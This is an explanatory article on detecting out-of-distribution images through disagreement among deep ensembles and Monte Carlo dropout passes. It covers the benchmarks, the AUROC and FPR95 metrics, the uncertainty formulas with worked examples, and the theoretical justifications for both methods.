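# Detecting out-of-distribution images from the disagreement of ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

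## What is an out-of-distribution image, and why does a classifier need help to notice one?

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their internal settings (the weights) from a large set of labelled example images. Out-of-distribution detection means noticing when a new image comes from a different source than those examples, so that a person or another program can treat the classifier's answer with caution.

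Suppose someone trains a network on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and then gives it a handwritten 7. The network is designed to choose among ten classes, from T-shirt to ankle boot, so it will label the 7 as one of them, perhaps with a high probability.

The last step of the computation explains why. For each class $k$ the network produces a raw number $z_k$, called a logit, which can take any value. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

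$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one over the known classes. For three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all three logits were 10 lower, as might happen if the image matched none of the classes well, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax therefore discards any sign in the logits' overall level that the image fits none of the classes.

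A softmax comes closest to "none of these" when it spreads probability evenly, giving each of ten classes 0.1, but this rarely happens. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that the exponential magnifies small differences. In the example above, doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it gave the top digit a probability of 91% on average.

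### New classes and changed appearance

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the classifier's training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift, where an image's appearance changes but its correct label does not, from semantic shift, where the image belongs to a new class and the classifier has no correct label to give.

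Noise or a different hospital's scanner can change an image's appearance without changing its class. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) left out white products because they hardly stood out against the pale background of the photographs, so a white shirt is unfamiliar to a network trained on these images. "Shirt" is still the right answer, and a good network might well give it. The handwritten 7 has no right answer among the clothing classes, so the only useful response is to flag the image. Work on OOD detection mostly concerns new classes, and "OOD" on its own usually means an image from one of them.

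OOD images also differ in how closely they resemble the training images. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has one class for automobiles and another for trucks, and Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that neither includes pickup trucks. A pickup truck therefore belongs to a new class for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but it looks very much like two of the classes the network was trained on. Researchers call such an image near OOD. A photograph of a house number would be far OOD for the same network. The line between near and far is a matter of judgement, and it depends on the training set as much as on the new image.

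### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can also be uncertain about a familiar image. Many of the shirts, T-shirts and coats in FashionMNIST look alike when shrunk to 28 by 28 grey pixels. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar et al., 2018) cites a human accuracy of only 83.5% on the dataset. If a blurred shape could be either a shirt or a coat, more training images would not help, because the pixels do not show which it is. Uncertainty about the label that remains even with unlimited data is called aleatoric uncertainty.

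The 7 raises a different problem. If ten people each train a network on FashionMNIST, all ten networks might classify clothes equally well. The training images determine how each network classifies a typical coat, but they barely constrain how it classifies a 7, so one network might output "trouser" and another "sandal". Uncertainty about which model is right is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training data of the relevant kind would reduce it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) attributes it to limited, biased or incomplete training data.

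A detector that flags every uncertain prediction will flag ambiguous shirts along with the 7s. Deep ensembles (several networks of the same design, trained separately) and Monte Carlo dropout (one network run many times with random units switched off) can be used to look for epistemic uncertainty by checking whether the predictions differ across networks or runs.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments use a few public image datasets. MNIST, the oldest of the small ones, contains handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. It is easy to classify, and Xiao and colleagues cite accuracies above 99.7%. They built FashionMNIST as a harder replacement, using product photographs from the online retailer Zalando. Its ten classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots, with 7,000 images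 of each. The two datasets are convenient to pair in OOD tests because they share the same image size, file format and split into training and test images, so a network trained on either accepts images from the other without code changes.

NotMNIST imitates the MNIST format with the letters A to J, taken from publicly available computer fonts. It has a hand-cleaned part of about 19,000 images, with roughly 0.5% of the labels wrong, and an uncleaned part of about 500,000, with roughly 6.5% wrong. The wrong labels matter little in an OOD test, because every letter counts as OOD whatever its label. KMNIST, which Clanuwat and colleagues introduced, contains ten characters of cursive Japanese from 35 books printed in the 18th century. Its images are also 28 by 28 pixels, with 6,000 for training and 1,000 for testing in each class. A single class can contain quite different shapes, because scribes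 wrote the same character in more than one way, but each shape is clear to a reader who knows the script.

The other collections are in colour. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, comes from *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011). Its images are digits cropped from Google Street View, also 32 by 32 pixels. The dataset catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extras. SVHN images belong to new classes for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but for one trained on MNIST they show the same ten digits in an unfamiliar setting.

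ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a benchmark with hundreds of object categories and millions of images. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) describes a version with more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, including "sea snake", "sandwich" and "vase".

### The standard test

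To test a detector, researchers treat one dataset as in-distribution and another as out-of-distribution. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) reason in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that images from a completely different dataset lie far from the training data, so the network's uncertainty on them should be high. The pairings have changed little since then. For example, Manchingal compares MNIST with FashionMNIST and KMNIST, and CIFAR-10 with SVHN.

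To test a detector, a researcher trains a classifier only on the training images of one dataset, such as FashionMNIST. She then computes a score for each FashionMNIST test image, which is new to the classifier but comes from the same source, and for each image in a second dataset, such as MNIST. A high score should indicate an OOD image. She picks a threshold, flags every image that scores above it, and counts the false alarms (ID images flagged) and misses (OOD images accepted). The false alarm rate is the share of ID images flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD images but raises more false alarms, so a result at one threshold is weak evidence of how the detector would do at another.

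Accuracy, the share of all images that the detector correctly labels as ID or OOD, is a poor measure of its performance. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that if one group is much larger, a detector can do well by always guessing that group. With 10,000 ID images and 100 OOD images, a detector that labels every image ID is 99% accurate.

The usual alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen ID image, with ties counting half. Suppose four ID images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.2 and 0.7. The OOD image at 0.7 scores higher than all four ID images, which gives four points. The one at 0.2 scores higher than one ID image and ties with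 two, which gives two points. The AUROC is six points out of a possible eight, or 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, while FPR95 uses only the threshold at which the detector keeps 95% of the ID images. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. The detector rejects the other 5% of ID images, which is its false alarm rate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector called ODIN, reports reducing FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

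FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers differ on which group is positive. In the definition just given, ID images are positive, so a false positive is an OOD image accepted as ID. Other papers treat OOD images as positive, so a false positive is an ID image flagged as OOD. In those papers, the same abbreviation can mean the share of ID images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. One detector can have very different values on the two measures.

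Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive, provided the sign of the score is reversed when the groups are swapped. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on that choice. With OOD as the positive group, precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that are flagged. For a CIFAR-10 network tested against photographs of scenes, the AUPR was 89% with ID as positive and 97% with OOD as positive. Much of that gap comes from the group sizes, since random guessing would have given 33% and 67%.

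### The maximum softmax baseline

The simplest score needs nothing beyond the classifier itself. Take the highest of the class probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, and flag the image if it is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in the paper that, according to the survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". They trained a small three-layer network on MNIST and tested it on five kinds of OOD image:

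| Images given to the digit classifier | AUROC | Mean maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 0.99 | 83% |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.96 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in black and white | 0.95 | 87% |
| Gaussian random noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| NotMNIST | 0.85 | 92% |

On NotMNIST, the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 92%, yet this score still ranked a letter as less familiar than a real digit in 85% of random pairings. The two columns are consistent because real digits usually received probabilities even closer to 100%. The score is therefore useless as a literal measure of confidence but fairly useful for ranking images. Even its ranking has limits. Real digits that the network misread had a mean probability of 86%, so letters, which had no correct answer, scored higher on average than misread digits. This may be partly because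 a capital I in a plain font looks like a 1.

Detection was also harder in their language experiments when the new text resembled the training data. A network that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, reached an AUROC of 0.80 in detecting words from tweets, but 0.61 for words from weblogs, which are closer to newspaper prose.

The 2021 survey still called the maximum softmax probability baseline nontrivial to surpass. Li and colleagues describe it as highly competitive on recent benchmarks, even though they argue that classifiers of this kind are the wrong tool for finding OOD images. It needs only one trained network and one pass per image. An ensemble of five networks, the default size that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend, takes about five times the computation to train and to run. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training but still needs many passes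 per image. Either method has to beat the maximum softmax probability by enough to justify the extra computation.

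## How is a disagreement score computed?

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo (MC) dropout both produce several sets of class probabilities for the same image. A formula then reduces those sets to a single number that is high when the sets differ. The same formulas work for both methods.

### Training a deep ensemble

The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues changes little about ordinary training:

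1. Make M copies of one network design, five by default, and give each copy its own random starting weights.
2. Train every copy on the full training set, shuffling the images into a different random order for each.
3. Give the new image to all M networks and record the class probabilities from each.
4. Average the probabilities class by class. The class with the highest average is the ensemble's answer.

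The recipe uses a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is already a proper scoring rule.

Every network in the ensemble is trained on the same images, even though the aim is to make the networks differ. An older technique, bagging, gives each network its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, or roughly 38,000 of FashionMNIST's 60,000. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging worsened their results, and that random starting weights and shuffling were enough for good performance.

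They also describe an optional extra, adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly in the direction that most hurts the network. If $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the weights and $\ell$ the loss, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \,\ell(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. Every pixel's value then changes by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The recommended $\varepsilon$ is 1% of the input range, or 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network trains on both the original and the altered image with the same label, which makes its predictions less likely to change abruptly near a training image. This improved results on MNIST at every ensemble size. On SVHN it helped a single network slightly, and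 the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. It also adds at least one more forward and backward pass to each training step, so many users may reasonably leave it out.

Ensembles of large networks often skip the usual first step of giving each member different random starting weights. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, uses ensembles of ten members. When these are built from a pretrained network, all ten start with the same weights and differ only through the randomness of further training. They are probably more alike than members trained from scratch, so two deep ensembles of the same size may differ a good deal in how readily their members disagree.

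### Running Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting their training images too closely. During training, it sets the output of randomly chosen units to zero, with a new random choice for each image. The dropout rate is the probability that any one unit is switched off. At test time, standard practice is to switch dropout off and scale down the weights to compensate, so the network gives one fixed answer per image.

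Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, and presented the result as approximate Bayesian inference. The procedure is:

1. Train one network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Keep dropout on at test time.
3. Run the new image through the network T times, switching off a new random set of units at each pass, and record the class probabilities.
4. Average the probabilities over the T passes.

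Monte Carlo dropout does not change the network, so it works on any network already trained with dropout. Some popular designs, such as residual networks, often have no dropout, so using the method on them would require adding dropout and retraining.

The user still has to choose the dropout rate, where to apply dropout and how many passes to run. All three affect the score.

The size of the score depends partly on the dropout rate, which people usually choose to prevent overfitting. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for their MNIST comparison and report that 0.5 did worse, while Hofman and colleagues used 0.5. A higher rate does not always produce more disagreement. Seoh (2019), in *Qualitative Analysis of Monte Carlo Dropout*, fitted a small network to 20 points on a curve. The spread of its predictions widened as the rate rose from 0 to 0.5, but narrowed again at 0.9,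 where the network had learned so little that its average prediction was nearly flat.

Seoh warns that some papers use "dropout rate" for the probability of keeping a unit. In Gal and Ghahramani's formulas, $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, so $p = 0.9$ corresponds to a dropout rate of 0.1.

The theory of Gal and Ghahramani assumes dropout before every layer that has weights. In their MNIST test, they applied it only before the last fully connected layer, as was usual for image networks at the time. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues applied it throughout the network. With dropout only near the end, the earlier layers compute the same thing on every pass, so the computer can save time by running them once and reusing the result. However, the passes then share one description of the image, and their outputs can differ only because of dropout in the later layers. If the early layers give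 a handwritten 7 the same description as a trouser, dropout in the later layers can't recover the difference.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes to draw smooth plots, but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Hofman and colleagues used 100. Seoh suggests 50 as a safe choice, based on how accurately the averaged prediction matched house prices in a small dataset. This is weak evidence about OOD detection, because an average can stabilize in fewer passes than the variance around it.

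Because each pass is random, running MC dropout twice on one image gives two slightly different scores. An image near the threshold might be flagged on one run and accepted on the next. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so going from 10 passes to 1,000 cuts it by a factor of ten. A deep ensemble gives the same score every time because its members stay fixed after training.

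### What the two methods cost

The M training runs of a deep ensemble are independent, so they can run in parallel on enough machines, but the user must store M sets of weights. MC dropout needs only one training run, but that run may have to be long. In Seoh's experiment with the 20 points, a network trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) captured almost none of the expected uncertainty, and training for 400 epochs helped only somewhat. The dataset was tiny, so these numbers would not carry over to image classifiers.

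MC dropout can require more computation than an ensemble once the system is in use. With the settings of Hofman and colleagues, an ensemble processes each image 10 times and MC dropout 100 times. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run at the same time, so the user waits no longer than for a single pass, although the total amount of computation stays the same.

Several methods try to get the benefits of an ensemble for less, and Hofman and colleagues include two in their package. A SubEnsemble shares most of the network among its members and trains only a separate final layer for each. A BatchEnsemble keeps one shared table of weights $W$ and gives each member two short lists of numbers, $r_m$ and $s_m$, which rescale the rows and columns:

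$$W_m = W \circ (r_m s_m^{\top})$$

Here $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shared table holds a million weights, and each extra member adds only 2,000 numbers, so the members can differ far less than separately trained networks can.

### From predictions to a score

Either method ends with a table of probabilities that has one row per member and one column per class. Write $p_{mk}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, with M members in all (for MC dropout, M is the number of passes). The averaged prediction is

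$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{mk}$$

**Predictive variance** measures how far the members' probabilities lie from that average, class by class, and adds up the results:

$$V = \sum_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{mk} - \bar p_k)^2$$

**Predictive entropy** measures how evenly the averaged prediction spreads over the classes:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

The entropy of the averaged prediction is zero when the average puts all the probability on one class, and highest when all classes are equally likely. A class with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for ten classes is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ nats.

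**Mutual information** subtracts the members' average entropy from the predictive entropy:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

When each member is unsure by itself, both terms are high and the difference may be small, but when the members are each sure of different classes, only the predictive entropy is high. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) explains mutual information as how much one would learn about the network's weights from being told the image's label. If the training data already determine how a network should classify the image, one would learn little about the weights from the label.

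Researchers usually treat the predictive entropy as total uncertainty, the average of the members' entropies as the aleatoric part and the mutual information as the epistemic part. This split is only an estimate. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues note in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) that the average entropy can be higher or lower than the true model's aleatoric uncertainty.

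### An example with four members

Suppose four networks sort images into shirts, coats and bags. For image A, all four assign almost all their probability to shirt. Image B is a blurred garment, and every network divides its probability evenly between shirt and coat. For image C, two networks assign all their probability to shirt and the other two assign all of theirs to coat.

| Image | Probabilities (shirt, coat, bag) | Predictive entropy | Members' average entropy | Mutual information | Summed variance |
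|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All four: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| B | All four: (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Two: (1, 0, 0); two: (0, 1, 0) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

For image C, the members' probabilities for "shirt" are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and each lies 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.25. The variance is also 0.25 for "coat" and 0 for "bag", so the total is 0.5. Each member puts all its probability on one class, so its entropy is zero and the mutual information equals the full predictive entropy, 0.69.

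The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for both B and C, so any formula that uses only the average, such as predictive entropy, gives them the same score. Variance and mutual information can distinguish them because they use the individual rows of the table. A disagreement score can therefore be low for an ambiguous garment whose predictive entropy is high.

The main weakness of the disagreement score is that it doesn't depend on whether image A really is a shirt. If all four networks gave (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to a handwritten 7, its score would be zero, the lowest possible value, and the detector would accept it. Predictive entropy would also be low. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so it must be low whenever the averaged prediction is confident.

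### Mutual information as distance from the average

Mutual information can also be written as an average distance between each member and the group. The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities $p$ is from another set $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. To compare each member with the averaged prediction, take the mean of the KL divergences and split the logarithm into two parts:

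$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{mk}\log p_{mk} \;-\; \sum_k \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{mk}\Big)\log \bar p_k$$

The first part on the right is minus the members' average entropy. In the other part, the bracket is just $\bar p_k$, so that part, with its minus sign, is the predictive entropy. Together they make

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = I$$

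Mutual information is zero only when every member gives exactly the same probabilities. Each member's probability has weight $1/M$ in the average, so $p_{mk}/\bar p_k$ is at most M and mutual information is at most $\log M$. On a ten-class problem, five members can therefore reach at most 1.61 nats, while 100 dropout passes could in principle reach 2.30.

One of the related measures that Schweighofer and colleagues describe compares every member with every other member, rather than with the average, and has no upper limit. If one member gives "shirt" a probability of 0.999999 and another gives it 0.000001, with the rest on "coat" in each case, the KL divergence between them is about 13.8 nats, while their mutual information is only about 0.69 nats. A pairwise score can therefore depend heavily on how close to zero the members' smallest probabilities are.

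### How variance relates to mutual information

Variance looks like a cruder measure than mutual information, and Smith and Gal call it somewhat ad hoc. They also give a reason why it works. Mutual information can be written as

$$I = \sum_k \Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{mk}\log p_{mk} - \bar p_k \log \bar p_k\Big]$$

For probabilities near 1, $\log p$ is approximately $p - 1$. Putting this in place of both logarithms gives

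$$I \approx \sum_k \Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{mk}(p_{mk}-1) - \bar p_k(\bar p_k - 1)\Big] = \sum_k \Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{mk}^2 - \bar p_k^2\Big]$$

Because the average of $p_{mk}$ over the members is $\bar p_k$, the terms without squares cancel, leaving the summed variance. Variance is thus the leading term of a series for mutual information, so the two should usually rise and fall together.

The approximation is rough, because many of the probabilities in a classifier's output are close to 0, where $p - 1$ is a poor substitute for $\log p$. A closer approximation, when the members differ only a little, comes from expanding around the averaged prediction instead:

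$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\text{variance of class } k}{\bar p_k}$$

Dividing by $\bar p_k$ gives extra weight to disagreement about classes with a low mean probability. Suppose that on one image, half the members give "shirt" a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.89, with the remaining probability on "coat". On another image, half give "shirt" 0.55 and half give it 0.45. The summed variance is 0.005 for both images, but the mutual information is 0.026 for the first, where the members are confident, and 0.005 for the second, where they are unsure.

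The better behaviour depends on what the score is for. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) lists properties that a good measure should have. One is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same if every member's probabilities shift by the same amount, as they do between the two images just described. Variance has this property and mutual information does not. However, a move from 1% to 11% for "coat" is an elevenfold change, and a score based on logarithms counts it as a larger disagreement than a move from 45% to 55%. Experiments are needed to find out which score better separates ID from OOD images.

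### Measuring variance one class at a time

Variance does not apply directly to a choice among several classes, since "shirt", "coat" and "bag" are not numbers. Sale and colleagues deal with this by turning the choice into a series of yes-or-no questions, one per class: is this a shirt, is this a coat, and so on. Each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a 0-or-1 outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. For each class, the total then splits into two parts:

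$$\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{mk}(1-p_{mk}) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{mk}-\bar p_k)^2$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about class $k$. The average of $p_{mk}(1-p_{mk})$ is the aleatoric part, which is large when individual members give uncertain predictions. The remaining term, the variance across members, is the epistemic part. Its sum over all classes is the predictive variance $V$.

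In the example with four networks, the total uncertainty about "shirt" is 0.25 for both B and C. B's uncertainty is all aleatoric because every member gives 0.5, while C's is all epistemic because two members give 1 and the other two give 0. Entropy and mutual information divide uncertainty in the same way, but with logarithms instead of squared error.

Keeping the classes separate can be useful. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on medical scans and show one scan for which epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask an expert to label more scans of those two diseases. An OOD detector needs a single number to compare with its threshold, so it uses the sum over classes.

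They also define a class-by-class version of mutual information, which applies the entropy formulas to each yes-or-no question and adds the results. For image C, "shirt" and "coat" contribute 0.69 nats each, for a total of 1.39, compared with 0.69 in the ordinary version.

### Why raw scores are hard to compare

Two papers can compute "variance" from identical predictions and report different numbers. Sale and colleagues sum the class variances, which gives 0.5 for image C, while Smith and Gal average them, which gives 0.17. Taking the largest class variance would give 0.25. The gap between the sum and the average grows with the number of classes. If a ten-class network produced the same split between two classes, the sum would still be 0.5 but the average would be 0.05.

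Scores also depend on other conventions. Some software divides by M − 1 instead of M to compute a variance, which raises every value by a quarter for a five-member ensemble. Sale and colleagues use base-2 logarithms for entropy, so a value of 0.69 nats becomes 1 bit. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define "disagreement" as the sum of the members' KL divergences from the average, rather than the mean of those divergences, so it equals M times the mutual information.

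Most of these choices multiply every score by the same constant. This leaves the ranking of images and the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold from one paper can't be used with the scores from another. Taking the maximum over classes instead of the sum can change the ranking. Suppose that six members are each certain of their answer. If they split evenly between two classes, the summed variance is 0.5 and the largest class variance is 0.25. If they split evenly among three classes, the sum rises to 0.67 but the maximum falls to 0.22. The three-way split is therefore rated more likely to be out-of-distribution under the sum, but less likely under the maximum.

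## Why should members disagree more on unfamiliar images?

Disagreement scores rely on the idea that training pushes the members towards the same answers on images like those in the training set but leaves them free to differ on other images. Suppose, for example, that a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. Training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to this pixel keep their random starting values. They don't affect predictions on the training images because they are always multiplied by 0. If a new image has a bright corner, however, these weights add a different random amount to the computation of each network in a deep ensemble, and the predictions may differ more.

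The example assumes plain training, but many people add weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. With enough weight decay, all the networks would learn to ignore the corner pixel and agree about the new image. MC dropout also behaves differently because it has only one set of weights, so every pass uses the same value for a given weight unless dropout removes it.

Unfamiliar images usually differ from the training set in their patterns rather than in a single pixel, as the thin stroke of a handwritten 7 differs from sleeves and heels. Separately trained networks are not guaranteed to respond differently to such a pattern, because networks with the same design and training images could learn similar features and make the same mistake.

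### The Bayesian version

Bayesian statistics turns this argument into a calculation. It starts with a prior, $p(\theta)$, which is a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$ before training. The training set $D$, with images $x_n$ and labels $y_n$, changes the prior into a posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_n p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)$$

Weights that give the training labels a high probability gain posterior probability, and the rest lose it. The prediction for a new image $x$ averages over all the weights that remain plausible:

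$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, but we can approximate it by drawing several sets of weights from the posterior and averaging their predictions. Each set of weights defines one member. If the draws represent the posterior well, the members agree on a typical coat, because every plausible network classifies it as a coat, and they disagree on a 7 if plausible networks make different predictions for it.

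In very small models the posterior has an exact formula. Take a model that predicts $wx$ from one input $x$ and one weight $w$, where the prior variance of $w$ is 1 and the noise in the training labels has variance $\sigma^2$. After training, the variance of the prediction is

$$\frac{x^2}{1 + \sum_n x_n^2/\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and 99 training inputs equal to 1, the variance at $x = 1$ is 0.01. If the model also has a second input, with its own weight, that was 0 in all 99 examples, the data contain no information about this weight, so its variance is still 1. A new example with both inputs equal to 1 then has a prediction variance of 1.01, about a hundred times that of a familiar example, as a disagreement score requires.

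A deep ensemble resembles this calculation but doesn't perform it. Training searches for weights with a low loss, so each network ends up near a peak of the posterior instead of at a random draw from it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes an influential interpretation of ensembles as approximate averages over several posterior peaks, but notes that the method lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches. It also describes anchored ensembling, a variant that approximates the posterior by pulling each network towards its own random draw from the prior. Plain training has a similar effect on the corner pixel's weights, which keep their random starting values.

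### Separate solutions in the loss landscape

Another explanation is that members can finish training with different weights. If each possible setting of the weights is a location and the training loss is the height of the ground there, training moves downhill from a random starting point. The landscape has many low places, so networks that start far apart can finish in different ones. These networks can do equally well on the training images but make different predictions on other images.

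Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10. They trained networks from different random starts and found that the networks' final weights were almost at right angles to each other, meaning they were essentially unrelated. The networks also classified many test images differently. They then generated variants of single trained networks in four ways, including MC dropout. The variants' predictions stayed close to those of the original network, even when their weights had moved far from the original weights.

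Inaccurate networks disagree easily because their errors are scattered. To allow for this, Fort and colleagues took the share of images on which two networks disagreed and divided it by the error rate. Separately trained networks still combined diversity and accuracy better than variants of a single trained network. The advantage grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks.

They also gave house numbers from SVHN to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how far five members' predictions diverged:

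| How the five members were obtained | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps away from one trained network | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian noise around one network | 0.087 |
| Independent Gaussian noise on each weight of one network | 0.034 |

Separate training runs produced more than twice the divergence of any alternative. The comparison did not include MC dropout, so the evidence that dropout passes are too similar comes from CIFAR-10 images, which are in-distribution. The formula that Fort and colleagues print, taken literally, gives five times the mutual information, so a divergence of 0.384 corresponds to about 0.08 nats, out of a possible 1.61. Even separately trained networks therefore disagreed, on average, far less than they could have.

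Paths of low loss can connect the solutions, so the picture of isolated valleys is also a simplification. The 2026 review describes the solutions as separated by barriers of high loss, and a straight line between two of them does cross such a barrier. But Fort and colleagues could also connect them by curved paths along which the loss stayed low. The predictions changed along these paths, while the accuracy barely changed. Disagreement depends on many different networks fitting the training data equally well, whether or not a barrier separates them.

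Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training images separately. Each change produced some diversity among the networks, but varying the starting weights produced more. This suggests that the members of an ensemble will disagree less if they all start from the same pretrained network than if they are trained from scratch.

### Dropout as approximate inference

MC dropout needs a different justification, because all its passes come from a single training run. Gal and Ghahramani justify it with the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. Near the training data, only functions that pass close to the observed values remain plausible. Far from the data, the kernel typically makes the function's values only weakly related to the observed ones,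 so the plausible functions differ more.

They argue that a network with dropout before every weight layer approximates a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several such processes. The argument uses variational inference, a technique that replaces a posterior too hard to compute with a simpler distribution $q$ and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close to the posterior as possible, as measured by KL divergence. For the weight matrix $W_i$ of layer $i$, their $q$ has the form

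$$W_i = M_i \,\text{diag}(z_i)$$

where each entry of $z_i$ is 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Every zero removes one column of the matrix, which is the same as switching off one unit. Only the underlying matrix $M_i$ is adjustable. They show that fitting $q$ approximately amounts to ordinary training with dropout and weight decay. On this reading, anyone who has trained a network with dropout has already fitted an approximate posterior, and each dropout pass is a draw from it.

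An experiment in "Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" gives some support to the idea that predictions disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Networks trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide made predictions beyond the end of the record. Ordinary dropout predicted an implausible value with high confidence. MC dropout was also wrong, but the spread of its predictions widened with distance from the data when the network used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With TanH units, whose output levels off for large inputs, the spread stayed bounded.

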